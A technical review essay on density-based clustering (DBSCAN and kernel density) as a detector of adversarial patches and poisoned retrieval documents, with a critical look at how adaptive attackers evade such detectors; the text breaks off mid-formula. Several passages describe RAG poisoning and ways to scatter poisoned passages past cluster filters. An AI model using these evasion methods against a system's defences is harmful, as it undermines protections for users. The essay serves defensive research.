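# Density-based clustering as a detector of adversarial inputs, and how adaptive attackers lower its detection rate

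## Adversarial inputs, DBSCAN, and how a cluster label becomes an alarm

Density-based clustering methods group data points that lie close together and leave points in sparser regions outside any cluster. Security researchers use these methods to protect machine-learning models from adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The usual reasoning is that altered inputs end up where normal data is sparse, so an algorithm that picks out isolated points should also pick out attacks. Many such detectors use DBSCAN ("density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise") or a related measure of how densely packed the data is around a point. How well these detectors work depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about them.

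### Altered inputs and sparse regions

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as test samples that stay similar to the original by some measure of distance but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. Well-known cases include altered stop signs that a vision model misclassified as speed limit signs. The attacker's change is called the perturbation. In many experiments, it can change every pixel in the image, but only slightly. A patch attack instead replaces one small area of the image with a conspicuous pattern, much like a sticker.

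The reason to look for adversarial inputs in sparse regions is that a model's answers are mostly right near its training examples, but training constrains them very little elsewhere. An attacker should therefore find a wrong answer sooner in a sparse region. There is some direct evidence for this with patches. In *Anomaly Unveiled*, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) cut attacked images into overlapping segments and measured how far each segment lay from the overall distribution of segments in its image. The distances formed two separate peaks, with the patch segments in the farther one. However, a patch is a strong and visible change, so this result is little evidence about faint perturbations. An adversarial input also only has to produce a wrong output, so it can lie in a dense region.

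### DBSCAN step by step

Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, introduced DBSCAN for tasks such as finding groups of houses along a river in earth-observation data. The algorithm takes a data set, a measure of distance and two settings, eps and minPts. The eps-neighbourhood of a point p is the set of all points q in the data set with dist(p, q) ≤ eps, and it includes p itself. The number minPts is how many points a neighbourhood must hold before it counts as dense. Every point then falls into one of three types:

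- A core point has at least minPts points in its eps-neighbourhood.
- A border point has fewer, but lies within eps of a core point.
- A noise point has fewer, and no core point lies within eps of it.

Clusters grow from core points by chaining. A point is directly density-reachable from a core point if it lies within eps of that point, and density-reachable if a chain of such steps leads to it. Every point in the chain except the last must be a core point, so a cluster can follow a long, crooked region but stops growing at its border points. Two border points in the same cluster cannot reach each other, so Ester and colleagues also define two points as density-connected if some third point reaches both. A cluster is a set of density-connected points that contains every point density-reachable from its members. Points that belong to no cluster are noise.

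The algorithm visits the points one after another. If it finds fewer than minPts points around an unvisited point, it provisionally labels that point noise and moves on. If it finds enough, it opens a new cluster and adds the neighbours, then the neighbours of every neighbour that is a core point, until there are no more points to add. A point provisionally labelled noise can still join a later cluster as a border point. A border point within reach of two clusters joins whichever one the algorithm finds first. The algorithm runs one neighbourhood search per point. Schubert, Sander and colleagues (2017) explain in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* that the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of points unless an index speeds up the searches. This matters for any detector that repeats the clustering whenever an input arrives.

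Choosing minPts and eps takes some judgement. For two-dimensional data, Ester and colleagues set minPts to 4 and read eps off a graph. They compute the distance from every point to its fourth-nearest neighbour and plot these distances from largest to smallest. Isolated points make up the steep left end of the curve and clustered points the flatter right end, and eps is the distance at the first "valley" between them. For data with more dimensions, Schubert and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that minPts should be twice the number of dimensions, or more if the data set is noisy or very large. They advise keeping eps as small as possible and say that noise should usually make up between 1% and 30% of the points. If the largest cluster holds more than 20% to 50% of the clustered points, they add, eps may be too large.

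These rules come from data mining, where leaving a tenth of the data unclustered does little harm. A detector that raises an alarm on every noise point needs a lower noise rate, because 10% noise on clean data means that it flags one normal input in ten. Designers of detectors therefore often tune the settings for their own purpose. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, for example, chose eps and minPts based on the accuracy of the classifier that their defence protects.

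### Five points, and what to do with a new one

Take the points 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0 on a line, with eps 0.15 and minPts 3.

| Point | Points within 0.15, itself included | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1 | border |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | core |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | core |
| 1.3 | 1.2, 1.3 | border |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | noise |

The first four points form a cluster, and 5.0 lies outside it. Moving the last point from 5.0 to 1.42 puts it 0.12 from 1.3 and 0.22 from 1.2.

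If a detector has already clustered the other four points and compares 1.42 with the result, 1.42 is still noise, because the only core points, 1.1 and 1.2, are both more than 0.15 away. The detector raises an alarm. If it instead clusters all five points together with the same settings, the neighbourhood of 1.3 holds 1.2, 1.3 and 1.42. This makes 1.3 a core point, so 1.42 joins the cluster as a border point and the detector raises no alarm.

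Both designs are valid uses of DBSCAN. Ester and colleagues define noise only for points in the data set being clustered, so whoever builds a detector has to choose a rule for inputs that arrive later. A detector that accepts only inputs within eps of a core point rejects 1.42. One that accepts inputs within eps of any clustered point accepts 1.42, because the border point 1.3 is close enough. Re-clustering with the new input also accepts it, but this requires a full run for each input, and new inputs can change the status of old ones. The result also depends on the settings. With eps at 0.2, 1.3 is a core point from the start and all three rules accept 1.42.

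Some designs avoid the question of how to label new inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cluster the segments of each image as a separate small data set, so every segment gets a label in the ordinary way. Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Beats Machine*, ran DBSCAN on all 1,194 of their factory images at once. That works for a finished collection, but a factory would still need a rule for labeling new images.

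### Two opposite alarm rules

Once every input has a label, the designer has to decide which labels are suspicious, and designers differ on this. The isolation rule, which follows directly from the sparse-region idea, treats isolated points as suspect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this rule. A segment that DBSCAN labels noise probably belongs to a patch, so their defence overwrites it with its average colour.

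The tight-cluster rule treats a dense group as suspect and scattered points as normal. It suits attacks that need many similar inputs. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. An attacker who wants to plant a false answer may insert several documents aimed at the same question, often written by the same language model, and these tend to lie closer to each other than legitimate documents do. TrustRAG uses K-means to split the retrieved documents into two groups, then looks for a suspiciously dense one. K-means is a clustering algorithm that assigns every point to one of a fixed number of groups and has no noise label.

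The tight-cluster rule also suits detecting trial-and-error attacks, in which someone sends a model many slightly different images to find one that fools it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a detector that stores past queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too close to several of them.

Which rule can work depends largely on how many inputs the attacker sends. In the five-point example, a single attack at 5.0 is noise. Three near-copies at 5.0 form a cluster, since each has three points within eps, so the isolation rule passes all of them. Defences that search for clusters of planted text can instead miss a lone poisoned text, because it may be labelled noise. *EcoSafeRAG* (2025) proposes adding "bait" texts with the same structure as likely poison, so that even one poisoned text has neighbours and forms a cluster with the bait. Attacked inputs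 can also be dense because one method produced them all. Rožanec and colleagues compared each image with a plain white one by a standard similarity measure and clustered the results. The attacked images formed their own cluster, with at most one noise point in the whole collection, so the isolation rule would have missed nearly all of them.

The two rules also raise false alarms on different kinds of normal input. The isolation rule flags rare but genuine cases. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), which uses DBSCAN to group images that cause errors in a neural network, notes that most rare cases end up as noise if there are too few of them to form a cluster. The tight-cluster rule flags harmless repetition, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a CCTV camera.

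Some detectors base their alarm on the clusters as a whole rather than on a single label. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) looks for images that carry the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into a model. It computes a sequence of feature vectors for each image, clusters them, and judges the image by the number of clusters, because a trigger leaves a gap that keeps the sequence from forming a single cluster. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) runs DBSCAN on the positions of strongly activated neurons, where a patch tends to show up as a dense spot. A small neural network then turns the number of clusters and the distances inside them into a detection score between 0 and 1.

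### Distance in high dimensions

Near and far points become harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows, because a distance adds up many small contributions whose chance variations largely cancel. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 are 0.33 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. If two such images are filled with random values between 0 and 1, each value contributes 1/6 to the squared distance on average, so the typical distance is about √(150,528/6), or 158. The standard deviation is again 0.24, so all such images are almost equally far from one another. DBSCAN would label nearly every image as noise with eps at 157, and would put practically all of them in one cluster with eps at 160.

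Real images are much more regular than random pixels, so the effect on them is milder but still present. Schubert and colleagues warn that the loss of contrast between distances makes eps hard to choose in high-dimensional data, and that it also affects DBSCAN variants that don't need eps.

A second drawback of raw pixels is that an altered image lies close to the normal original, so it is not isolated. In many experiments, an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Under that limit, the altered image is at most about 12 from the original, on the scale where two random images are 158 apart. The difference must grow somewhere between the network's input and output, because the model has to turn it into a different answer.

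For both reasons, most detectors measure distance between features, the numbers that a network computes from an input. An input typically has hundreds or thousands of features, fewer than its pixels, and inputs with similar content have similar features. The patch defence of Chattopadhyay and colleagues is an exception because it clusters the raw pixel values of its segments. Clustering can still fail on features. When Rožanec and colleagues clustered features from a pretrained image network with eps 0.3 and minPts 10, DBSCAN labelled 1,010 of the 1,194 full images as noise, so a detector that flagged all the noise points would have been useless.

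### Relatives of DBSCAN

HDBSCAN* is a hierarchical version of DBSCAN that needs no eps. It covers every density level, so one run can find both a tight cluster and a loose one. It also has no border points. Only core points belong to a cluster, so at a radius of 0.15 the points 1.0 and 1.3 in the example would count as noise.

Kernel density estimation computes a density at every location instead of assigning a label. It places a small bump, the kernel, on each data point and adds up the heights of the bumps at each location, so the sum is high in crowded regions and low in empty ones. Schubert and colleagues point out that DBSCAN's test for core points is a special case that uses a flat bump of radius eps and a density threshold of minPts divided by the number of points.

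Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an input to its k-th closest data point, or the average distance to the k closest. In DBSCAN, a point is core exactly when the distance to its (minPts − 1)-th nearest neighbour is at most eps. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* uses the average distance and treats small values as suspect, whereas a detector that looks for inputs in sparse regions would suspect large ones.

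Unlike a cluster label, kernel density and nearest-neighbour distance apply to any new input without an extra rule, and they give a detection score that the designer can compare with a threshold suited to the application.

### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Moving the threshold usually raises or lowers both together. In *BackdoorIDS*, for example, a smaller clustering radius exposes more backdoor images but also flags more clean ones. The 2019 query detector starts from a chosen false positive rate and sets its threshold so that it would flag only 0.1% of the training images if they arrived as queries in random order.

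The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The adversarial input has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector catches two of the three attacks and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one normal input.

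The AUC does not depend on the threshold or on the proportion of attacks in the data, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but a rather poor measure of whether one is usable. If attacks are rare, the detection rate at low false positive rates matters most. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, and proportionally fewer at lower false positive rates, has an AUC of about 0.9, but it catches only about 1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

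Studies of poisoned documents often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacks that make the model give the attacker's answer. An attack can pass the filter without producing that answer, so the success rate is not necessarily 100% minus the detection rate.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST calls anything in between grey-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the learned parameters. White-box attacks make strong assumptions about what the attacker knows, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

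Attacks also differ in whether they take the detector into account. A fixed attack is designed only to fool the model, and researchers then check whether the detector catches it. An adaptive attack tries to fool the model and evade the detector at the same time, for instance by including the detection score in the quantity it minimises. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, but how much an attacker knows about the system and whether they try to evade the detector are separate questions. An attacker can know every parameter of a classifier and still run a fixed attack, because they do not know about the detector or do not bother to evade it. Someone who cannot see inside the system may also learn from a published paper that it removes tight clusters, and spread their documents out to avoid this. *GuardRAG* (2026) proposes a defence that prunes suspicious clusters of retrieved passages,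 and tests it against an attack of this sort. The attack splits five poisoned passages into groups of three and two, with different wording and content, so that they are less likely to form one cluster.

### Generative models

Some attackers build their inputs with a generative model, which learns the distribution of a dataset and produces new samples like those in it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real data. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it, and can then generate new samples by decoding random codes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps, so it can turn pure noise into a realistic sample.

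Such models threaten a density-based detector because they are good at imitating normal data. A sample that resembles the training data closely enough will lie in a dense region, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. But using a generative model is not the same as adapting to a detector. A GAN that learns only to fool a classifier while looking realistic is a fixed attack with respect to the detector, so a detector that withstands it has not been tested against an attacker trying to evade it. An adaptive attacker may not need a generative model, since iterative optimisation of the pixels can also lower a detection score. Attackers can also combine the two methods. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model draft poisoned documents and then swap words in them to scatter the documents in feature space and evade filters that look for tight clusters.

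## DBSCAN detectors for tampered images and adversarial patches

Between 2022 and 2025, three research groups built image defences around DBSCAN. One clustered whole photographs, another clustered pieces of a single photograph, and the third clustered active neurons inside the network under attack. The defences therefore differ in what counts as a dense region and in how they use cluster labels to flag an attack.

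### Factory photographs, 2022

Rožanec and colleagues used images of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands, where the company wanted to set up automated quality inspections faster. They proposed using one model to check each image for tampering and a second to then inspect the product. They created the tampered images with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the pixels in many small steps. Each step moves in a direction that increases the model's error, then trims the total change to keep it within a set limit. The researchers do not give the limit, but they note that a person can easily tell the attacked images from the normal ones.

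They tried three ways of describing an image. The first was an embedding, a list of numbers that the pretrained image network ResNet-18 computes near its output. The second was a histogram, which counts the pixels at each grey level from 0 to 255. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the image and a plain white one. They computed each description for the full image and for two narrow strips cut from it, then ran DBSCAN on the resulting nine data sets with eps 0.3 and minPts 10.

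SSIM gave the cleanest result, with one cluster for each class. The formula helps to explain why. SSIM compares two images window by window, using the mean, variance and covariance of the pixel values. A white window has no variance, so the formula reduces to

SSIM = (2μw + c₁)/(μ² + w² + c₁) × c₂/(σ² + c₂)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance in the image's window, w is the pixel value of white, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. With the usual constants and pixel values from 0 to 255, c₂ is 58.5. On a perfectly smooth surface the second factor is 1. If an attack moves every pixel up or down by 8 at random, σ² rises to 64 and the factor drops to 0.48. If it moves them by only 1, the factor stays at 0.98. The feature is thus largely a measure of graininess. It suits a strong attack on a smooth object, but it would register much less of a faint attack, or of one on a textured surface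 where σ² is already large. Rožanec and colleagues themselves leave open whether SSIM can pick up weaker attacks.

The histograms probably did better than reported. Rožanec and colleagues count them as a failure because DBSCAN formed only one cluster and labelled 621 of the 1,194 full images as noise. But they also report that the histograms scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the labels match the true classes (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All these figures fit a collection of 591 images of one class and 603 of the other, in which DBSCAN labelled the whole first class as noise, along with 30 images of the second class when it used the full images and only 12 and 15 when it used the two strips. The published figures do not show which class was the attacked one. If it was the first, the isolation rule would have caught every attack, with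 a false positive rate of 2% to 5%.

Embeddings did worst, with DBSCAN labelling most images as noise, but this may be due more to eps than to the feature. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so distances between them are on a different scale from distances between single SSIM values, and an eps that suits one is unlikely to suit the other. The researchers report no tuning of eps or minPts, but they chose SSIM as the best feature by checking results on the same images against the true classes.

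The study's supervised results are also hard to reconcile with its clustering results. K-means separated the classes perfectly on all nine data sets, but logistic regression and CatBoost, which learn from labelled examples, never scored above 0.023 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes little sense for SSIM. If each image has a single SSIM value, the two clusters that DBSCAN found must lie on separate stretches of the number line, and one cut-off between them would tell the classes apart. Logistic regression should have found that cut-off easily. My best guess is that the supervised models were scored incorrectly, but I can't check this from the paper.

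Even if DBSCAN splits clean and attacked images perfectly into two clusters, a detector still needs a way to identify which cluster holds the attacks. A factory would also see far fewer attacks than this collection, where they made up about half of the images. With minPts at 10, DBSCAN would label the first nine attacked images as noise, and the tenth could turn them into a cluster, so an alarm would have to respond to both noise points and new clusters. The PGD attack was not designed to evade the check, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

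### Pieces of one image, 2024

Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for patches by cutting each image into segments with a 40-by-40-pixel window that moves in steps of 8 pixels. DBSCAN then labels the segments, and the defence replaces each one labelled as noise with its mean colour before passing the image to the classifier. Using the lowest or highest pixel value instead of the mean worked less well.

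They tested three pretrained classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and Caltech-101. The patches came from two attacks. LaVAN put its patch in a fixed corner of the image, while GoogleAp put it in a random place. For each attack they made patches in five sizes, from 38 to 50 pixels across, and trained each patch on 1,000 images. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the network gets 78.4% of clean images right:

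| Patch width in pixels | GoogleAp, no defence | GoogleAp, with defence | LaVAN, no defence | LaVAN, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38.8% | 67.1% | 10.2% | 63.6% |
| 41 | 21.1% | 67.2% | 8.3% | 61.8% |
| 44 | 14.2% | 60.9% | 4.8% | 64.7% |
| 47 | 9.0% | 64.7% | 1.0% | 68.9% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 67.4% | 2.0% | 62.1% |

Larger patches lower the undefended network's accuracy far more, but patch size hardly affects accuracy with the defence. Across all three networks, defended accuracy ranges from 57% to 71% on ImageNet and from 71% to 82% on Caltech-101.

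These figures are all classification accuracies, not detection rates. An image counts as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, even if DBSCAN found only part of the patch or the wrong region. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't give a false positive rate either. The closest substitute would be the defended networks' accuracy on clean images, but the figures they give for this are identical to the baseline accuracies in their tables. Those figures are probably for the undefended networks, since overwriting parts of images would normally reduce accuracy at least slightly.

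A more serious problem is that minPts appears to be larger than the number of segments in an image. The paper reports eps 0.4 and minPts 1,201, both tuned on the final accuracy. An image S pixels wide has room for ⌊(S − 40)/8⌋ + 1 window positions in each direction. The paper does not state S, but these networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 24 positions each way and 576 segments in total. At that size, no segment could have 1,201 neighbours, so DBSCAN would find no core points and label every segment as noise, and the defence would overwrite the entire image. It is hard to see how a classifier could get 67% of such images right.

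An image would have to be at least 312 pixels wide to have 1,201 segments. At that width it would have 1,225, so a core segment would need 98% of them as neighbours. But a 38-pixel patch away from the edges overlaps 81 to 100 segments, or about 7% to 8%. Unless many of these still looked like the rest of the image, there would again be no core points. If the settings are correct, the images were therefore probably wider than 312 pixels. minPts may also belong to a different window size. With 20-pixel windows in steps of 5, both within the range the researchers tried, a 224-pixel image has 1,681 segments.

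The eps value of 0.4 is also unclear, because the paper does not name its distance measure. A 40×40-pixel colour segment has 4,800 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the distance is Euclidean, two segments are within 0.4 of each other only if they differ by no more than about 0.006 per value, or 1.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Almost no segments of a normal photograph are that similar. With another measure, 0.4 could allow much larger differences.

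A high minPts does make sense in principle. Because the windows overlap, one patch appears in dozens of segments, and with a low minPts those segments could form their own cluster and pass as normal. But other researchers cannot reproduce the reported accuracies from the published values, though the accuracies may well come from settings that worked. They are also weak evidence that DBSCAN in particular finds patches, and they may be somewhat too high, since the researchers mention no separate images for tuning.

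Two related defences from the same group help show how much the clustering contributed. In *DefensiveDR*, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023) compressed the whole image instead of searching for a patch. They used singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns and can drop the weakest ones. This raised accuracy from 38.8% to 66.2%, within a point of the DBSCAN result. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they also fine-tuned the classifier on patched images.

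*ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) kept the segments but replaced DBSCAN with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and treats a point as an outlier if few splits separate it from the rest. The regions it flagged overlapped the true patch up to 20% more than those DBSCAN flagged. ResNet-50 reached 75.6% accuracy against the 38-pixel GoogleAp patch, compared with 67.1% for the DBSCAN version, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.3%. Part of the gain came from compressing the suspicious region instead of filling it with its mean colour, as the earlier design did. Still, the group's own comparison gives little reason to prefer DBSCAN for this task.

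In the main experiments, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not account for the defence when making the patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then trained an adaptive patch to keep the mean and spread of its colours close to those of random segments from clean images. The segments on this patch no longer formed a separate peak of distances, but the attack was weaker, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy only from 78% to 67%. The researchers take this as a sign that an effective patch is bound to look anomalous.

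That conclusion goes further than the test. They give no accuracy with the defence on, so it is unknown how often DBSCAN still caught the adaptive patch. If it caught none, accuracy would be 67%, the same as the defended network scores against an ordinary GoogleAp patch of 38 pixels, so the attacker would have been no worse off for adapting. The patch also matched only two summary statistics, and within bounds that kept its spread at least 1.5 times that of the clean segments. An attacker who worked directly on distances between segments might find a stronger patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested ODDR against a similar adaptive patch and report accuracy both without and with the defence. The patch lowered accuracy to 73%, and the defence raised it to 76%.

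### Active neurons at many thresholds, 2025

SpaNN, by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, is a detector in the stricter sense because it scores each image without changing it. It starts from the output of the first convolutional layer of the network under attack, where each neuron responds to a small area of the image. SpaNN sums the layer's channels into a two-dimensional activity map, then makes 20 black-and-white maps from it. Each marks the neurons whose activity is at or above a threshold, which rises from 0% to 95% of the highest activity in steps of 5%.

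DBSCAN then clusters the marked neurons in each map, with eps 1 and minPts 4. An eps of 1 limits a neuron's neighbours on the grid to the four directly above, below and beside it. minPts counts the neuron itself, so a core neuron needs at least three marked neighbours. A solid three-by-three block therefore forms a cluster, with its corners as border points. A line one neuron wide does not, because no neuron in it has more than two marked neighbours. The researchers chose these values by reasoning about the grid, without tuning them for accuracy, and used them for every data set.

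For each map, SpaNN records the number of clusters, the average distance within clusters, how much that distance varies between clusters, and the number of marked neurons. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked examples turns the resulting 80 numbers into a detection score. SpaNN uses many thresholds because an attacker could fairly easily imitate a clean image at a single threshold, but should find it harder to imitate how the clusters change over the whole range.

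Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on object detection, where a patch on a person or object is meant to keep the model from finding it, and on image classification, where the patch is meant to cause a wrong label. They compared SpaNN with four other defences and measured accuracy over equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The table gives the results for single patches that fooled the model.

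| Data set and task | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, finding people | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Pascal VOC, finding objects | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, classification | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, classification | 98.8% | 95.0% | 90.2% | 75.9% | – |

Some of these differences are small. On INRIA, the patch succeeded on only 66 of the 288 test images. With an equal number of clean images added, SpaNN's accuracy corresponds to 13 errors and Themis's to 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lead on Pascal VOC is more reliable because it is based on about 1,400 successful attacks.

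SpaNN's clearest advantage is with patches that fail to fool the model. Themis and Jedi cover up a suspicious area and raise an alarm if the model's answer changes, so they tend to miss attacks that had no effect. On ImageNet, Themis falls to 59% on failed single patches, while SpaNN stays at 96%. SpaNN also does about as well with two or four patches as with one. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) also uses DBSCAN, but only to merge overlapping boxes around detected objects. Its settings leave no noise points, so DBSCAN's labels are not used to raise alarms.

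SpaNN's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds and does not depend on the number of patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues recommend ten thresholds as a compromise. With four, accuracy against an ordinary patch on INRIA is 95%, compared with 97.6% for the full twenty. ObjectSeeker, by contrast, runs the object detector on 120 masked copies of each image by default. SpaNN's main practical drawback is that its small network must be retrained for each data set and each model it protects.

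It is less certain how much of the performance comes from DBSCAN. The researchers removed each of the four statistics in turn, and the full set did best on three of the four data sets. But one of the statistics, the count of marked neurons, needs no clustering, and they did not test it alone. That test would show how much the other three together add to detection.

SpaNN was also the only one of the three DBSCAN detectors to face an attacker who used its detection score. Byrd Victorica and colleagues had the attacker minimise

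(1 − γ) × (loss for fooling the object detector) + γ × (SpaNN's detection score)

and trained five patches for each of seven values of γ between 0 and 0.95. A higher γ puts more weight on stealth. As γ rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the share of patches that fooled the model fell faster. The researchers conclude that SpaNN is robust to an attacker who knows it.

I put limited weight on this result. The attacker needs to know which small pixel changes would lower the score, but a neuron is either marked or not, and DBSCAN's labels change in jumps, so small changes mostly leave the cluster statistics as they are. The paper does not explain how the optimisation got around this. If the score gave the optimisation little guidance, a higher γ would mainly have weakened the attack, and that alone could have made both curves fall. This would also fit the finding that Themis and Jedi, which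 the attacker had not targeted, became worse at catching the same patches. The paper also plots success and detection separately, but a defender most needs to know the share of images on which a patch both fools the model and escapes detection.

### Patches that look natural

Ordinary adversarial patches look like garish noise. Since 2021, researchers have used generative models to make patches that resemble a dog, a cartoon or another picture that would look normal on a T-shirt. The GAN versions search a generator's possible outputs for one that also hides a person from an object detector. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) introduced a version that uses a diffusion model trained on natural images. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a variant that runs the diffusion on compressed images.

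Adversarial patches that look natural are less effective against object detectors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on 94,000 patched images. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how many people the object detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Without any defence, three ordinary patches lowered the score to between 34 and 44. A natural-looking patch made with a GAN left it at 73, and one made with a diffusion model left it at 71.

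Most of the defences did little against the two natural-looking patches. SAC, which tries to outline and remove the patch, raised the score by 12 to 18 points for the ordinary patches but by almost nothing for the natural ones. NAPGuard raised it by 24 to 43 points for the ordinary patches, 8 for the GAN patch and 3 for the diffusion patch. Part of this gap is because the natural patches did less damage, which left less for a defence to repair. With SAC in place, the object detector still scored higher against the natural patches than against the ordinary ones.

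Earlier work attributed the difficulty of detecting natural patches to their having less fine detail. Zheng and colleagues found hardly any difference in fine detail, and think the difficulty arises because natural patches do not resemble the patches that defences were trained to detect. Retraining NAPGuard on a wider range of patches supports this explanation, as it raised the score under the diffusion patch from 71 to 86. The comparison covered 11 defences, but none of the three that use DBSCAN.

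A method like that of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which learns nothing from known patches, compares a patch with the rest of the same photograph. A picture of a dog may be typical of photographs in general and still stand out from the pavement and coats around it. Looking natural may therefore not be enough for a patch to evade such a defence, but this is a guess for DBSCAN, because *Anomaly Unveiled* reports results only for LaVAN and GoogleAp patches.

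The closest evidence comes from ODDR, which uses an isolation forest on the segments and then looks for groups of overlapping outliers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it on natural-looking patches, made with a GAN, that hide people. With the defence, average precision on INRIA was 65% for these patches and 82% for an ordinary patch. On CASIA, a set of indoor scenes, it was 87.5% and 93.5%. But ODDR also undid a larger share of the successful attacks when the patch was natural-looking, 90% compared with 61% on CASIA and 47% compared with 44% on INRIA. The results therefore do not clearly show that natural-looking patches are harder for this kind of defence.

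For object detection, the comparison with the four other defences tested SpaNN on a diffusion patch from *Diffusion to Confusion* that was not in its training data. In a separate experiment, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on clean images alone, with random numbers in place of attacks. This makes the comparison between the two kinds of patch fairer, because neither was used in training. The table shows SpaNN's accuracy with 20 thresholds and how often each patch fooled the model.

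| Data set and number of patches | Accuracy, ordinary patch | Accuracy, diffusion patch | Attack success, ordinary patch | Attack success, diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one | 96.2% | 87.5% | 80.9% | 22.9% |
| INRIA, two | 97.6% | 92.7% | 51.4% | 21.5% |
| Pascal VOC, one | 84.2% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 28.5% |
| Pascal VOC, two | 86.8% | 76.4% | 59.1% | 26.0% |

The diffusion patch is harder to detect in every row, by 5 to 12 percentage points, but it fools the model much less often, so most attackers would do better with an ordinary patch. A single ordinary patch on Pascal VOC succeeds 74% of the time, and SpaNN would have to detect well over half of the successful ones before the diffusion patch became the better choice.

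Byrd Victorica and colleagues also ran SpaNN on two harder parts of GAP, a public collection of patched images, and it beat NAPGuard on both. One part has 828 attacked images and 22 clean ones, and the other has 584 and 16. With so few clean images, a single false alarm raises the false positive rate by 5 or 6 percentage points, so these results are weak evidence of how SpaNN would perform at the low false positive rates a working system needs.

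These natural-looking patches were not adapted to the defence, and the adaptive patches in the SpaNN and ODDR studies did not come from a GAN or a diffusion model. None of these studies trained a generator to evade the clustering as well.

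## Density scores of 2017 and 2018, and the attacks that defeated them

The DBSCAN detectors assume that adversarial inputs lie where normal data is sparse, an assumption that predates them. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several scores for how normal an input's surroundings look, and other researchers soon attacked them. The best-known density score appeared in March 2017, and an attack on it followed in May. A score based on nearest neighbours appeared in January 2018, and an attack on it followed in February.

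Most of this work used three collections of small images. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

### Kernel density in feature space

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the common view that natural images fill only a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. They reasoned that because a faint perturbation does not turn a cat into a dog, it must push the image off the cat manifold without putting it on the dog manifold. If the model then classifies the image as a dog, the image should lie unusually far from the dog images in the training data.

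Their score measures this with kernel density. For an input x that the model assigns to class t, it is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

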